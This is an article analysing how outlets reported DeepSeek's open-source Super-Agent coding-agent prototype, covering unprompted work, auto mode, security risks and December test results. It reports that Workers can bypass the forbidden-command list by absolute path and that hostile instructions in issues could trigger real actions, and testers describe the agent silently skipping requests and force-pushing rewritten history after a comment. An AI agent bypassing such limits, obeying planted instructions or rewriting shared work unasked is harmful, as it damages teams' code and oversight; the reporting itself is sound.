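
A day earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the "new open-source offering" can monitor developers' group chats and suggest solutions "without being summoned". Bloomberg attributes this to the Harness team's WeChat post. The post does describe such a case, but it comes from DeepSeek's internal version, not the downloadable code that Bloomberg was describing. Bloomberg quotes the public prototype's manual in the next paragraph, so readers have little reason to suspect that the two statements concern different software.

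Constantin, writing for The Next Web on the same day, repeats the claim that the agent offers solutions without being asked, attributing it to Bloomberg. Later in the article, Constantin cites DeepSeek's principle that the agent acts only when someone asks or when a team's rule allows it, and adds that the public code differs from the internal version. Together these facts resolve the apparent contradiction, but they are several paragraphs apart, so readers have to connect them.

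### How both descriptions can be accurate

Bloomberg's phrase describes the moment the agent starts work without being called, while DeepSeek's principle concerns what the team agreed to beforehand. Both can apply at once, just as a night guard who sees smoke calls the fire brigade without waiting for the owner to ask, because the owner gave that instruction when hiring the guard.

Suppose Mei writes a rule in March that the agent should investigate bug reports, and the ticket company switches to auto mode. In November, Jonas complains to a colleague that refunds are broken again, and an hour later the agent opens a pull request. Jonas could rightly say that the agent acted on its own, and Mei that it followed her rule. Jonas might still be annoyed that nobody had told him about the rule.

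DeepSeek's principle is therefore less strict than the word "only" suggests, because the team can write broad rules. If Mei had written "fix anything that looks broken", the agent could start work on almost any complaint and still follow the principle.

Both descriptions overstate what the public prototype will do when a team first installs it, DeepSeek's cautious-sounding principle slightly and Bloomberg's phrase much more. In default mode, a written rule isn't enough for the agent to start work.

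### Which reports blur the two versions

Other outlets also attributed the internal version's ability to start work unprompted to the public code. Smith (2026) wrote *DeepSeek Wants Coding Agents to Stop Waiting for Instructions* for DevOps.com, a trade site for people who run and update software. In the summary, Smith says the "open-source Super-Agent prototype" can start bug fixes without direct prompting. In *DeepSeek wants to steal Claude Code and Codex’s lunch*, published by Digital Trends, Pal (2026) promises an agent that "does not wait around", though the summary more carefully describes what it "aims to" do.

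These descriptions have some basis, since the prototype may start work unasked in auto mode if a rule covers the case. But both summaries leave out that a team has to switch to that mode first.

*DeepSeek unveils 'Super-agent' design to handle multiple tasks in parallel* (2026), published by the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, attributes the unrequested bug fixing to a system that DeepSeek runs internally. The next paragraph describes the public prototype as different and not ready for production use. 爱范儿 opens more dramatically, with an AI quietly submitting a fix while programmers are still debating the bug, but it also attributes this to the internal version and explains that the open-source prototype implements only part of the design.

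字母榜's article on the news site ifeng.com is somewhere in between. It begins by describing Super-Agent as a colleague who looks into a reported bug without being tagged. It explains only later that this example comes from the internal version and that the GitHub prototype is not the complete system. It doesn't mention that the prototype would leave such a bug alone by default.

The Russian business daily Kommersant avoided the confusion by leaving out the unprompted repairs. Its article *DeepSeek показала ИИ-помощника для выполнения задач из рабочих чатов* (2026) describes an agent that takes work from people with the right permissions or under rules the team has set. It also repeats the developers' warning that the code may contain errors and their advice to check and adapt it before use.

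雷峰网 published the plainest correction a month later, on 1 December. It cited Bloomberg's phrase, explained that it refers to DeepSeek's internal version, and said that the public version by default only notes what it would have accepted. The testers also complained that many outlets had reported a research prototype as a product launch.

### SecurityLab on what Workers can run

SecurityLab.ru, a Russian security news site, published the fullest early account of the security risks on the same day as Pogorelec's article. The account, *DeepSeek показала ИИ-диспетчера* (Antipov, 2026), describes much the same access rules, but also draws on the prototype's documentation of how Workers carry out their tasks. A Worker runs commands with the rights of a user account on the computer, without separate confirmation.

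The prototype has a list of forbidden commands and separate task folders, but according to Antipov, DeepSeek states that neither is a full security boundary, because a Worker can still start a program by its absolute path (its full location on the disk). The list may stop a Worker from running a forbidden program by habit, but it won't do much to stop someone who has read about this workaround in the documentation.

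In Antipov's judgement, a model's mistake, or a malicious instruction in an issue or comment, could now lead to a real action in the team's systems, whereas a chatbot would only have given a wrong answer. This seems fair given the documentation. Antipov reports no actual attack, and adds that DeepSeek recommends starting with narrow permissions and keeping human checks on critical operations.

Antipov also reports, though Pogorelec does not, that if a team sets up auto-merge, the standard instructions allow it only for pull requests that the agent prepared, that have the necessary approvals, and that change fewer than 200 lines. The limit makes review easier, but a one-line change could still refund every customer twice. Since Pogorelec reports that the host has no merge rules of its own, the 200-line limit is presumably also just an instruction the model is expected to follow.

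The two security sites' reports are consistent. Both Pogorelec and Antipov explain what the host prevents, but only Antipov explains how much a Worker can do once the host has let a request through. A team deciding whether to install the prototype needs to know both, and the second is more urgent.

### DevOps.com's four concerns

In the summary for DevOps.com, Smith names permissions, pipeline security, observability and code verification as new challenges for the teams that would run such an agent. A pipeline is the series of automated steps that test and release code. Observability means being able to tell from a system's records what it did and why.

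At the ticket company, these concerns would mean that someone has to decide what the agent's account can access, and whether its unreviewed code may run in tests that have access to the payment password. If Jonas asks why his bug report was not acted on, Mei needs a way to find out. Before Tomas approves a repair, he needs better evidence that it works than the agent's own statement.

Smith presents these four points as challenges, not as faults found in the prototype. They apply to nearly any coding agent with write access, so a team can't use them to judge whether DeepSeek's prototype is better or worse than its rivals, but they are still a useful checklist. The list doesn't include the privacy of the people in the chats.

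### 字母榜 on boundaries

字母榜 argues that the more proactive an agent is, the more its sense of boundaries matters. Each order limits what an agent does if it only waits for orders, but when an agent looks for work itself, the team has to explain in advance which results need approval and when the agent must stop and ask.

This is a good argument, but the Chinese expression for "sense of boundaries", 边界感, usually describes a tactful person who doesn't intrude on others. Much of the article is about that kind of tact. 字母榜 writes that a good agent shouldn't turn 20 group messages into 20 notifications for someone to confirm, and calls keeping quiet Super-Agent's greatest strength.

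For a security engineer, a boundary is something a program can't cross even when the model makes a bad decision. An agent can be tactful and still have access to every file on the computer. 字母榜 says the agent shouldn't act without permission, but bases this on DeepSeek's stated rules and doesn't examine how well the software enforces them. The drawback it warns readers about is the number of tokens the agent uses.

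### What the early reports left out

Pogorelec, Antipov, 字母榜, Коммерсантъ and Global Times all describe an agent that takes work from a team's conversations. None of them discusses how this could affect colleagues who never ask it for anything, for example if a private remark ends up in a public pull request. None explains how long the prototype keeps its records or who can open them, and only Antipov warns about hostile instructions.

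Global Times comes closest to describing the privacy risks. It reports that DeepSeek acknowledged security and privacy risks in the design article, particularly when cloud agents access people's own devices. That concern applies to the wider design, because the public prototype lacks the separate cloud component.

These omissions are understandable, since the five reports appeared within two days of the release. A reporter can look up an access rule in the documentation, but the privacy risk depends on which chats a team connects, which model it uses and whether its repository is public.

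### What testers found by December

The early reports also said little about whether the prototype does what its documentation promises. 雷峰网 tested this, and asked in its headline who supervises the AI that supervises the other AIs. The testers recall a story in which Wei Zheng, an adviser to the Tang emperor Taizong, tells him that a ruler becomes wise by listening to many people and blind by trusting only one. A Super-Agent user hears about all the Workers through the Router, and has no obvious way to discover what the Router missed.

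Their first trial happened to show this, when the timing fault made the agent skip all five requests. The testers estimated that about a third of issues posted at random moments would be skipped the same way. They considered a lost request worse than a slow one, because nobody knows it is lost. The trial is a good example of Smith's concern about observability, since the web panel showed no Workers running and the testers had to read the source code to find out why.

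The testers also interrupted running tasks. In one trial, a tester changed the instructions in a comment on a pull request. The agent took the comment for a code review and, following one of the prototype's rules, added the tester as a co-author of each change. To do that, it had to rewrite changes it had already uploaded and replace them on GitHub with a force push, which can erase a colleague's work on a shared branch. This did no harm because the branch held only the agent's own changes and the agent used a safer form of the command. The tester had only wanted a different repair and probably didn't expect the agent to rewrite the branch's history in response to a comment.

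In one trial, the agent halted within 35 seconds of being told to stop. In another, the order came after the agent had delivered its work. The agent closed the task but left the pull request open and didn't reply. The testers also gave it a vague request and expected a question, since its documented instructions are to ask one specific question at a time, but it didn't ask any.

DeepSeek could have learned of the missed requests much earlier. A user reported the fault on 31 October, the day of the release, and another reproduced it on 2 November. The next day a user posted a patch that makes the prototype look back a further five minutes. When 雷峰网 published its test on 1 December, other users had replied to these reports but DeepSeek had not. Users had described this fault on GitHub before most of the press coverage appeared, so a team that tries the prototype would benefit from reading the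 reports there as well as the news.
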